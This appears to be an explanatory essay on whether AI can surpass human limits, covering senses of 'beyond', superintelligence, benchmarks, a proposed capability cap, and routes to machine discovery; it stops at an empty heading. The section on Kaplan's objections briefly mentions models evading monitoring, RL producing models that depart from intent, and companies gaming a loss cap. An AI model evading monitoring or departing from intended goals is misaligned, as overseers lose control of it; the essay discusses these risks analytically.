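# Can machine intelligence go beyond human limits, and what would that mean?

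## What could "beyond human limits" mean?

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as proving theorems, playing chess or planning experiments. Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers disagree about how far it can go. Some think machines will only ever find what people could also have found, given enough time. Others expect machines to find truths that no human mind could understand. Part of this disagreement is about words, because "beyond human limits" has several meanings, and a machine can satisfy one while falling well short of another.

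"Beyond human limits" can mean that a machine knows something nobody knows, or that it understands something nobody could understand. People often confuse these two claims. A single new theorem would establish the first, but no number of new theorems would establish the second if people could follow the proofs.

Discovery and understanding are easy to confuse because, while people made all the discoveries, they usually had to understand a thing in order to discover it. Philosophers of science could therefore treat the two as one human practice, as *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out. There were exceptions, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it acts. The difference between discovery and understanding seldom mattered then, but it matters a great deal when machines make discoveries.

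### Knowledge and capacity

The limit of knowledge is the boundary of what people have found out so far, and it moves with every discovery. The limit of capacity is the boundary of what human minds can find, follow or conceive, which does not change as people learn more.

Archimedes illustrates the difference between a limit of knowledge and a limit of capacity. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that his powers of thought were comparable to Einstein's but that he still had almost no chance of discovering relativity. On the paper's imagined scale from 0, for prehistoric knowledge, to 1,000, for the discovery of relativity, Archimedes is at roughly 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Einstein had 50 steps left and Archimedes had 850, some of which were experiments that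 cleverness could not replace. Physics students of ordinary talent learn relativity today, with brains much like those of people in ancient Syracuse. So the theory was far beyond the limit of knowledge in Archimedes' time but, as far as anyone can tell, within the limit of human capacity.

The limit of capacity depends on how much help people may have. Something is within reach in principle if people could attain it given unlimited time, patience, writing materials and teaching, with no change to the human brain. It is within reach in practice if people can attain it with the time and resources they have. "In principle" is a very generous standard. A proof that would take one reader ten thousand years meets it. So does an idea that no person would ever have thought of alone, if people could learn it from someone or something that already had it.

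A limit in practice can also look quite different from a limit in principle. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis think that if science ever runs out, it will feel like sinking into a swamp rather than hitting a wall. In *The end of science?* (2020), they describe researchers who put more and more resources into each advance and get less and less from it, without ever reaching a point where the next advance is impossible. This is a limit in practice. Only the wall would be a limit in principle, and researchers facing diminishing returns may find it hard to tell whether there is one further on.

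### Five senses of "beyond"

The possible meanings run roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. Nobody has found it yet. Programs that search for formal proofs have resolved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and have proved dozens of open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the workings of language models might be. These results were new to everybody. So was every theorem that people ever proved, on the day they proved it.

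2. No single person could find it in a lifetime. The search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012, took thousands of people and an accelerator 27 kilometres round. Boudry and colleagues think it probably true that no single scientist understands all the details of the discovery, let alone could have made it.

3. Humanity could not find it in any realistic time without the machine. Detailed climate projections are like this. The largest supercomputers carry out more than a billion billion operations a second. If eight billion people each did one operation a second, without sleep, they would need about four years to match one second of that, and over 300,000 years to match a day.

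4. People can check it but do not understand it. Even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why a chess engine's move is better than the alternatives. They trust the move because the engine wins, as *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) puts it.

5. People could never understand it, however long they tried and however good their teachers. The usual example is an analogy. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, and some philosophers think people stand in the same position towards some truths about the world.

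The obstacle in the first three cases is the time and labour that discovery takes, and in the last two it is understanding. The cases are not strictly ordered by difficulty, because a result can be hard to understand without being hard to find. A chess engine can produce a baffling move in a second, while a result that takes a supercomputer a month may be easy to explain.

The fourth sense depends on the difference between checking a result and understanding it. Checking establishes that the result is correct, by hand or by machine, while understanding means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, adapt it and use it on new problems. People can gain knowledge by taking a reliable source's word for it, but they can't gain understanding that way, because they have to grasp the reasons themselves. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes this point central to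 what science is for. A machine could therefore add to what people know without adding to what they understand. *Xeno-Interpretability* compares this with the Strugatsky brothers' novel *Roadside Picnic*, in which people recover artefacts that a non-human intelligence seems to have left behind. They can observe what the objects do and sometimes use them, but they don't know the principles behind the design.

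People may be able to understand a theory even if they can't picture what it describes. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, the way everybody can picture a cube, but mathematicians can work out how many edges and faces it has, describe its symmetries and project it into three dimensions. Boudry and colleagues use this example to distinguish having an accurate representation of a thing from having an immediate, intuitive feel for it. By the definition just given, mathematicians understand tesseracts perfectly well, because they can explain them and solve new problems about them.

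Unlike the other senses, the fifth has no direct human example that anyone can give, because anyone who could explain an idea that people cannot grasp would have grasped it. The literature therefore uses dogs as examples instead. For the same reason, when a machine delivers a result that people do not understand, they cannot tell at that point whether they ever will.

### What the central argument concedes

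The central argument on this subject is that machines may make discoveries no single person has made, but that each of these discoveries is within human reach in principle. On this view, machines can go beyond human limits in the first three senses: they can produce new results, results too large for one life, and results too laborious for the whole species. People may for a while have results they can check but do not understand, but no result has to stay that way. The physicist David Deutsch, the best-known defender of this view, said in *Scientific American*'s *Is science infinite?* that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees, holding that some truths are permanently closed to human minds.

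"For a while" means only that the condition can end, not that it will. It could last forever if nobody funds the work of understanding machine results, or nobody has the patience for it, even though people were always capable of understanding them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* warns that a scientific community can accumulate impressive knowledge while gradually losing the ability to understand or challenge it. Someone can worry about that outcome and still accept the central argument.

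The argument is also hard to test. A new theorem, however spectacular, is not evidence against it if people can learn the proof. Counterevidence would have to be results that able people still fail to grasp after long study with good explanations. Even then, a defender could always ask for more time, because the claim sets no time limit. The opposite claim is no easier to establish, because its supporters would have to show that the failure is permanent.

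### Whose limits?

Three further choices change the answer, and writers on the subject often make them without saying so.

The first question is whether "human limits" means the limits of one person or of all civilisation. One person's limits are modest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that people divide knowledge into disciplines because no person can master all of science. By the standard of one person, the physics community went beyond human limits well before AI did. Boudry and colleagues think this is the wrong standard, because many minds working together can understand what none could alone, and a scientist draws on both colleagues and predecessors. That seems right for the Higgs boson, where someone understands each part of the work and others understand how the parts fit together. It is less clear for a theory that a machine might produce in a thousand pieces,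 if some specialist can follow each piece but nobody sees why the whole theory holds. Calling that "collective understanding" would save the central argument, but it would stretch the meaning of "understanding" a long way.

Tools raise a similar problem. People cannot detect ultraviolet light, X-rays or radio waves unaided, but they can with film, Geiger counters and antennas, so it would be odd to describe ultraviolet light as beyond human limits. Tools for thinking work in much the same way. Writing extends memory, and mathematics lets people reason about things they cannot picture, which is why the definition of "in principle" includes writing materials. A computer that carries out steps a person has laid down is similar to writing materials, only much faster. But an AI system that finds the result itself is what people are being compared with. Counting it among their tools would settle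 the question by definition, because nothing a machine discovered could then be beyond people equipped with machines. A fair comparison therefore has to exclude that system, at least from the stage of discovery, though it can later teach people what it found.

"Human limits" could also refer to what people know today or to everything they will ever know. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and report on the prospects of its people. Because human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, the visitors conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. Human biology has barely changed since, yet physicists now have theories of both. The visitors mistook a limit of knowledge for a limit of capacity, and anyone who lists what people cannot think today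 risks the same mistake. The story has a weakness as evidence, because it draws only on ideas that people eventually reached. Any ideas they were never able to reach would leave no trace in the history of science.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Most writers on AI take their way of dividing up what it would mean to surpass people from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". He distinguishes three forms, which Sotala restates in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind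 and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Speed alone could take a mind beyond human limits in the first three senses. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a mind running a million times faster than its keepers and called this "weak superhumanity". Such a mind would do about 2,700 years of thinking in one day. It would soon find things that nobody had found, that no one could find in a lifetime, and that humanity could not find in any useful period. Its results might also pile up unread, so that people could check them by machine long before anyone understood them. But speed alone cannot produce a result that people could never understand, because a mind that is merely fast does what a human mind does, and a person with unlimited time could retrace each step.

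Nearly the same conclusion applies to collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, says that it is strongest on tasks that can be split among many workers at once, and that a single system of comparable speed could probably do whatever the collective does. If the members are no cleverer than people, a person could in principle follow what each of them contributes. Whether anybody could follow the whole is uncertain, and the answer depends on whether "human limits" means the limits of one person or of civilisation.

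Only quality could take a machine beyond human limits in the fifth sense. Vinge imagines a dog whose thinking has been sped up enormously, and asks whether even a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it a single human insight. Presumably they would not. If extra time doesn't help the dog, then the unlimited time in the definition of "in principle" helps people only if their limits are not like the dog's. Bostrom's examples point the same way. Some animals fail to acquire human abilities even when human instructors train them intensively, and Sotala takes this to mean that they lack the capacities they would need to use what they observe.

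Still, a quality superintelligence need not produce anything that people could never understand. *Superintelligence 5* describes it as able to carry out intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice", which leaves open whether people could understand the results. Understanding a discovery can be much easier than making it. A great many people have learned relativity, though hardly anyone could have discovered it in 1915. A machine might be as far above Einstein as Einstein was above his students, and people might still be able to learn from it.

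## Where do machines already outperform people, and how is that measured?

AI systems already beat people at many tasks, from chess to diagnosing difficult illnesses in simulated patients. The evidence is nearly always a test on which a machine scored higher than a group of people. The meaning of the score depends on who those people were and what help they had.

### What a "superhuman" score compares

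A test can compare a machine with average people, trained experts, the best expert alive, or a team of experts with reference works and software. A machine that easily beats the average person may still lose to the team. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) defines "human level" as matching people across virtually all tasks. Only humanity as a whole meets this standard because, as the paper notes, no single person performs every task as well as the person who is best at it.

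Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis shows how much an AI's measured lead depends on the people it is compared with. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. Space Daily's *Microsoft's experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) describes an earlier round in which the system solved up to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. In the study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, generalist physicians with reference materials got 36% of the very hard cases right and the AI got 83%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The AI's score was nearly the same in both rounds, but its lead fell from about 65 points to 47. The two rounds may have differed in other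 ways too.

On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A team of specialists would presumably have come closer to the AI's score. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. A planned hospital study may make this clearer.

These comparisons measure what particular people did in the time they had, so they don't test the limit of capacity, which is what people could do in principle with unlimited time and teaching. Most tests also need an answer key. Doctors had already worked out the diagnoses in the journal's cases, so even a perfect score would show only that the machine can find what people have found. It could be far better than any one doctor and still be within the limit of knowledge. Results that nobody had before, such as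 the mathematical proofs of 2026, are a different kind of evidence.

### Far above people on some tasks, below them on others

Machines do less well at completing whole projects. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%. This is a very fast rise, but the best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects. The index can't measure superhuman work, because a project done ten times better than the freelancer's counts the same as one done equally well.

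Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. One small organisation's work is a narrow sample, but the results suggest that models with equal benchmark scores can perform quite differently at real work.

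Models also fail at things that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) from 544 such questions. They report that the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did on text. The researchers started from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the exam shows real weaknesses but exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use.

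Models that can prove theorems mathematicians had failed to prove for decades may still misread a simple picture, and averaging such abilities into one score hides this difference. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot establish how much better one is than another, because a small increase in score might reflect a huge increase in ability or hardly any. For example, Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard as GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't mean it is twice as capable.

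### Tasks with a ceiling

Sometimes a score stops rising because models have nearly reached the highest score the test allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A harder test would give scores room to rise.

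Other limits come from the task itself. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can play it better, and AI Impacts adds that in tasks like choosing lunch from a menu, people already get most of the possible value. A machine can still do these things faster or more cheaply. In Go, by contrast, even the best human players left a lot of room for improvement.

Chance also limits how well anyone can forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know today. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, and no intelligence can expect to do better. Someone who says 65% will average 0.2125, so a superintelligence would have almost no advantage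 over a competent person on this question.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that relatively few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations are severe enough for AI to far outperform people. In other tasks, including some important ones, they think much of the error is irreducible because the world is partly random, and people may already be close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

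The evidence since is mixed. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, were still ahead on ForecastBench, an ongoing contest on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. They scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so the lead may already be gone. But only a wide and lasting machine lead would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor, because a narrow one is what we would expect if both sides were near the ceiling on accuracy.

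In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while a persuader tried to talk them into particular answers. The language model was more successful than human persuaders with a financial incentive, even when arguing for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money. However, the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and the stakes were small. Talking someone out of a quiz bonus is much easier than talking them out of their savings. But the model tested is now well out of date, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

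A more general problem with the argument is that human performance doesn't show how high the ceiling is. The 70% in the example depended on "everything anyone could know". A machine that reads every local newspaper and shipping record may have good reason to assign 90% where a well-informed person would assign 70%, and then its ceiling is higher. Some uncertainty would remain, because chaotic systems magnify tiny measurement errors. How much would remain in elections or wars is an open question, and a long run of contests between people and machines is probably the best way to find out.

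### A proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason, which is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This worry would apply even if no truths were closed to human minds, because a system that took people a century to understand would still be hard to control.

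Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), who writes on learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came, then

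perplexity = exp[ −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N ]

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/4 every time has a perplexity of exp(log 4), or 4, the same as a random guess among four equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the formula uses the geometric average of the probabilities. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which corresponds to perfect prediction.

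The figures OpenAI published are losses, the logarithms of perplexity, so they can be below 1. *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the figures, lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for models that solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers such small changes important because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes other methods as mostly harnessing what that training produces.

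Perplexity scores a model's next-word predictions without comparing them with people's, so it can't show how far AI exceeds humans. A direct comparison wouldn't help much either, because machines overtook people at this task years ago, when they were still much worse at most intellectual work. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next word than even quite small models of the time. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), the writer Mike Brock objects more broadly that nobody has ever justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts.

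### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code, with feedback on the results. This can make them much more capable while the loss stays the same. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

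| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat by changing their training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as good. The researcher Vladimir Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to words that do occur, but this puts no limit on how clever it can be. Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement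 learning environments, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a substantial slowdown but not a fixed limit on how capable AI becomes.

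Kaplan would track loss alongside the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the two disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss. Pachocki concedes, in 杨's account, that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Because text is partly unpredictable, loss has a floor that no model can get below, and he expects that small improvements near the floor could bring large gains in intelligence. If he is right, a limit expressed in perplexity would be hardest to set near the floor, where it would matter most.

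## How can a machine that learned from people discover what no person knows?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. Many critics conclude that a model can only recombine the ideas in that text, perhaps in new ways, and can't find anything beyond them. If this recombination objection is right, machines cannot get far past the limit of knowledge, let alone the limit of capacity.

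### The recombination objection

Information theory seems to support the objection. Under a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add to the information the data contain about their source. Training and running a model are both kinds of processing, so it seems to follow that a model's answers cannot contain more information about the world than its training data did. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes a related argument. It attaches a date to every item of training data and sets out conditions under which language models are bound to fail at generating scientific data beyond their training distribution.

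Some experimental evidence also fits the objection. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to pick which of two rival accounts, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, was a reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used real names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they used invented ones. Among the historical cases, it still got only relativity right, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. So the model was probably remembering the history of science rather than judging the theories. But it had only 20 billion parameters and the test had only five pairs, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models.

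The argument from information theory would also rule out discovery in mathematics. Everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic is in some sense already contained in them, yet mathematicians still discover theorems. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to the standard measures of information, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, the number 8,051 and its prime factors, 83 and 97, are the same information. Anyone else has to work out the factors, and learns something by doing so. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Unlike the standard measures, it can increase through computation alone.

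The inequality still limits what a model can learn when the data don't settle the answer. For example, no amount of thinking about old books will reveal how an unrecorded coin toss came out. A model, like a person, needs new observations to answer such questions.

A language model called talkie gives some idea of how much recombination can cover. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes its training, which used only historical text up to the end of 1930. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), the researchers showed it a few example Python programs and a function that encodes messages with a simple cipher, and it correctly wrote the matching decoder. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, but Python didn't exist in 1930. Ciphers and inverse operations did, so a critic can still call this recombination.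 However, much human discovery is recombination in that sense too, so the objection doesn't distinguish machines from people.

### Predicting text can take more knowledge than writing it

People often write down things that they could not have predicted. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human intelligence therefore does not limit a system that learns by prediction. Someone can write "8,051 = 83 × 97" by choosing the two primes first and multiplying them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a scientific paper after running the experiment, while a model has to anticipate the outcome to predict the text well.

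*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, gives a fanciful example. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, but he never worked out the laws behind their motion. An AI trained to predict each entry in his journal would do better the more it understood how planets move, so training would reward it for knowing more than Brahe did.

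Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that rewarding a model for knowing more doesn't guarantee that it will know more. *If Anyone Builds It* itself mentions studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can predict many orbits fairly well from surface patterns without learning the law that governs them.

Neuroscience provides better evidence that language models can predict results more accurately than experts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts of recent papers and made a second version of each with a different result. Test-takers had to pick the real one. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as a model's choice. The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. The human score rose to only 66.2%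 when the researchers counted just the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on a question. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must also have been using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

Choosing between two results is much easier than thinking of an experiment, and researchers already knew the answers. But the same ability could be used to forecast the results of experiments that nobody has run, which would be beyond human limits in the first sense. A forecast would also be beyond human limits in the second sense if it depended on more papers than one person could read in a lifetime. In either case, the forecast would not be beyond human understanding, since people could look for the pattern behind it.

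Critics who say that a model "only predicts the next word" are describing how it learns, which leaves open what it has to learn in order to predict well. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people, described at the same level, are predictors of their next sensation.

### Averaging out errors

A model can also beat its teachers without knowing anything that none of them knew. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

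0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the vote is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the advisers. With eleven such advisers, it would be right about 92% of the time.

Language models can take such a vote implicitly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games by players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500, but only at low "temperature", a setting that makes a model nearly always choose the move it assigns the highest probability. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move is often sensible. At normal temperature a model also reproduces the blunders. However, a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' games were less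 varied.

Voting can work even if the advisers are usually wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the false answers were scattered over many possibilities and the true one was usually the most common. Voting doesn't help when people make the same mistakes. If the three advisers all learned from the same faulty textbook and are always wrong on the same questions, their vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser.

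Averaging achieves the first sense mainly in long tasks. Someone who gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a 20-step argument without error about once in 1,250 attempts, while eleven such people deciding each step by majority vote will do it about once in five. The result could be new even though somebody already knew how to do each step, and for the same reason it wouldn't be hard for people to follow. Zhang and colleagues say their work is not evidence that models can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

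### Learning from trial and a reliable check

Once a model goes beyond what its data settle, it produces falsehoods along with discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio between them for statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If a share γ of the model's guesses about such statements are true on average, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood when γ is one half, and one for every nine falsehoods when γ is one tenth, which is more like ambitious science.

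Uzunoglu and colleagues estimate how much there is to discover using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If 30% of the observations in a sample are of things that turned up exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of something new is roughly 30%. They trained models on materials science and gene regulation data, varying the share of facts that appeared only once, and tested them on results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on a larger share of one-off facts consistently made more discoveries. In their theory, one-off facts also lead to more falsehoods, so a model needs some way to tell these from discoveries.

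The rules of a board game provide a perfect check on the result, because they determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaGo, known for its surprising move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. A search then tried possible continuations, which usually gave better moves than the network's first guess. The program played both sides to the end of the game. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner, so the next games began with a slightly better network.

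David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind reported that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Someone playing four games a day would need more than 3,000 years to play that many. The recombination objection does not apply here, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games to recombine. Finzi and colleagues point out that everything the closely related AlphaZero learned came from short rules and a lot of computation.

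Companies now use a similar method to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model writes many attempts at a mathematical or programming problem. A program checks the final answer, verifies the proof or runs the code, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. AlphaProof, for example, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs that the proof assistant Lean could check. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, these models start from human text, but training rewards any approach that passes the check, even if no person would have tried it.

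Learning by trial takes machines beyond human limits in the first two senses, as AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games suggest. It can also do so in the fourth sense, because a proof assistant accepts a correct proof whether or not anyone understands it. Nothing in the method keeps results simple enough for people to grasp. But people may still be able to learn a strategy they would never have found, so this isn't evidence for the fifth sense. The method also depends on easy and reliable checks, which are available in games and formal mathematics but not in much of science.

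### Joining what separate experts know

Some discoveries need only two known facts that nobody has put together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes, rarely cited each other. The fish oil papers reported that it makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and the Raynaud's papers reported that patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped those whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

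Both halves of the idea were in print, so in one sense this was pure recombination, but nobody had known of the connection. A model that has read both literatures is well placed to find such connections, though it won't necessarily do so. Abreu and colleagues tested this with their invented facts. One simulated expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that place, and the model had to say who governs the person's birthplace. It got 34% of these questions right, against 20% for simple shortcuts based on which words occur together. When it could write down the intermediate step, it got over 60%. Reasoning in writing therefore seems to help a great deal, at least for the one-billion-parameter model in this experiment.

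Breadth takes a machine beyond human limits in the second sense almost by definition, since no person can master every field. It may also do so in the third sense, because there are so many pairs of fields to check for connections. Ten thousand specialised literatures would make about 50 million pairs. If checking a pair took one researcher a day, a thousand researchers would need about 137 years. But each connection could be as easy to understand as Swanson's, which takes a minute to explain, so breadth alone gives no reason to expect a machine to go beyond human limits in the fifth sense.

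### Search on a scale no team could match

A machine can discover something new even if nearly all its guesses are wrong, as long as there is a reliable way to check them. Suppose one candidate in ten million solves a problem. A person testing one every ten minutes without a break would need about 190 years to test all ten million, while a machine testing a thousand a second would need less than three hours. DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2024, used a language model to write short programs and another program to score them. It then gave the best ones back to the model as examples for the next attempt. FunSearch found mathematical constructions that nobody had known.

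This is the clearest route to the third sense, because the obstacle for people is the amount of work. The size of the search does not determine whether people could ever understand the result. A successful candidate may be short and easy to follow, even after many failures. If it is long and has no visible pattern, people may be able to check it without understanding it, which is the fourth sense.

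### When discovery slows, and when it stalls

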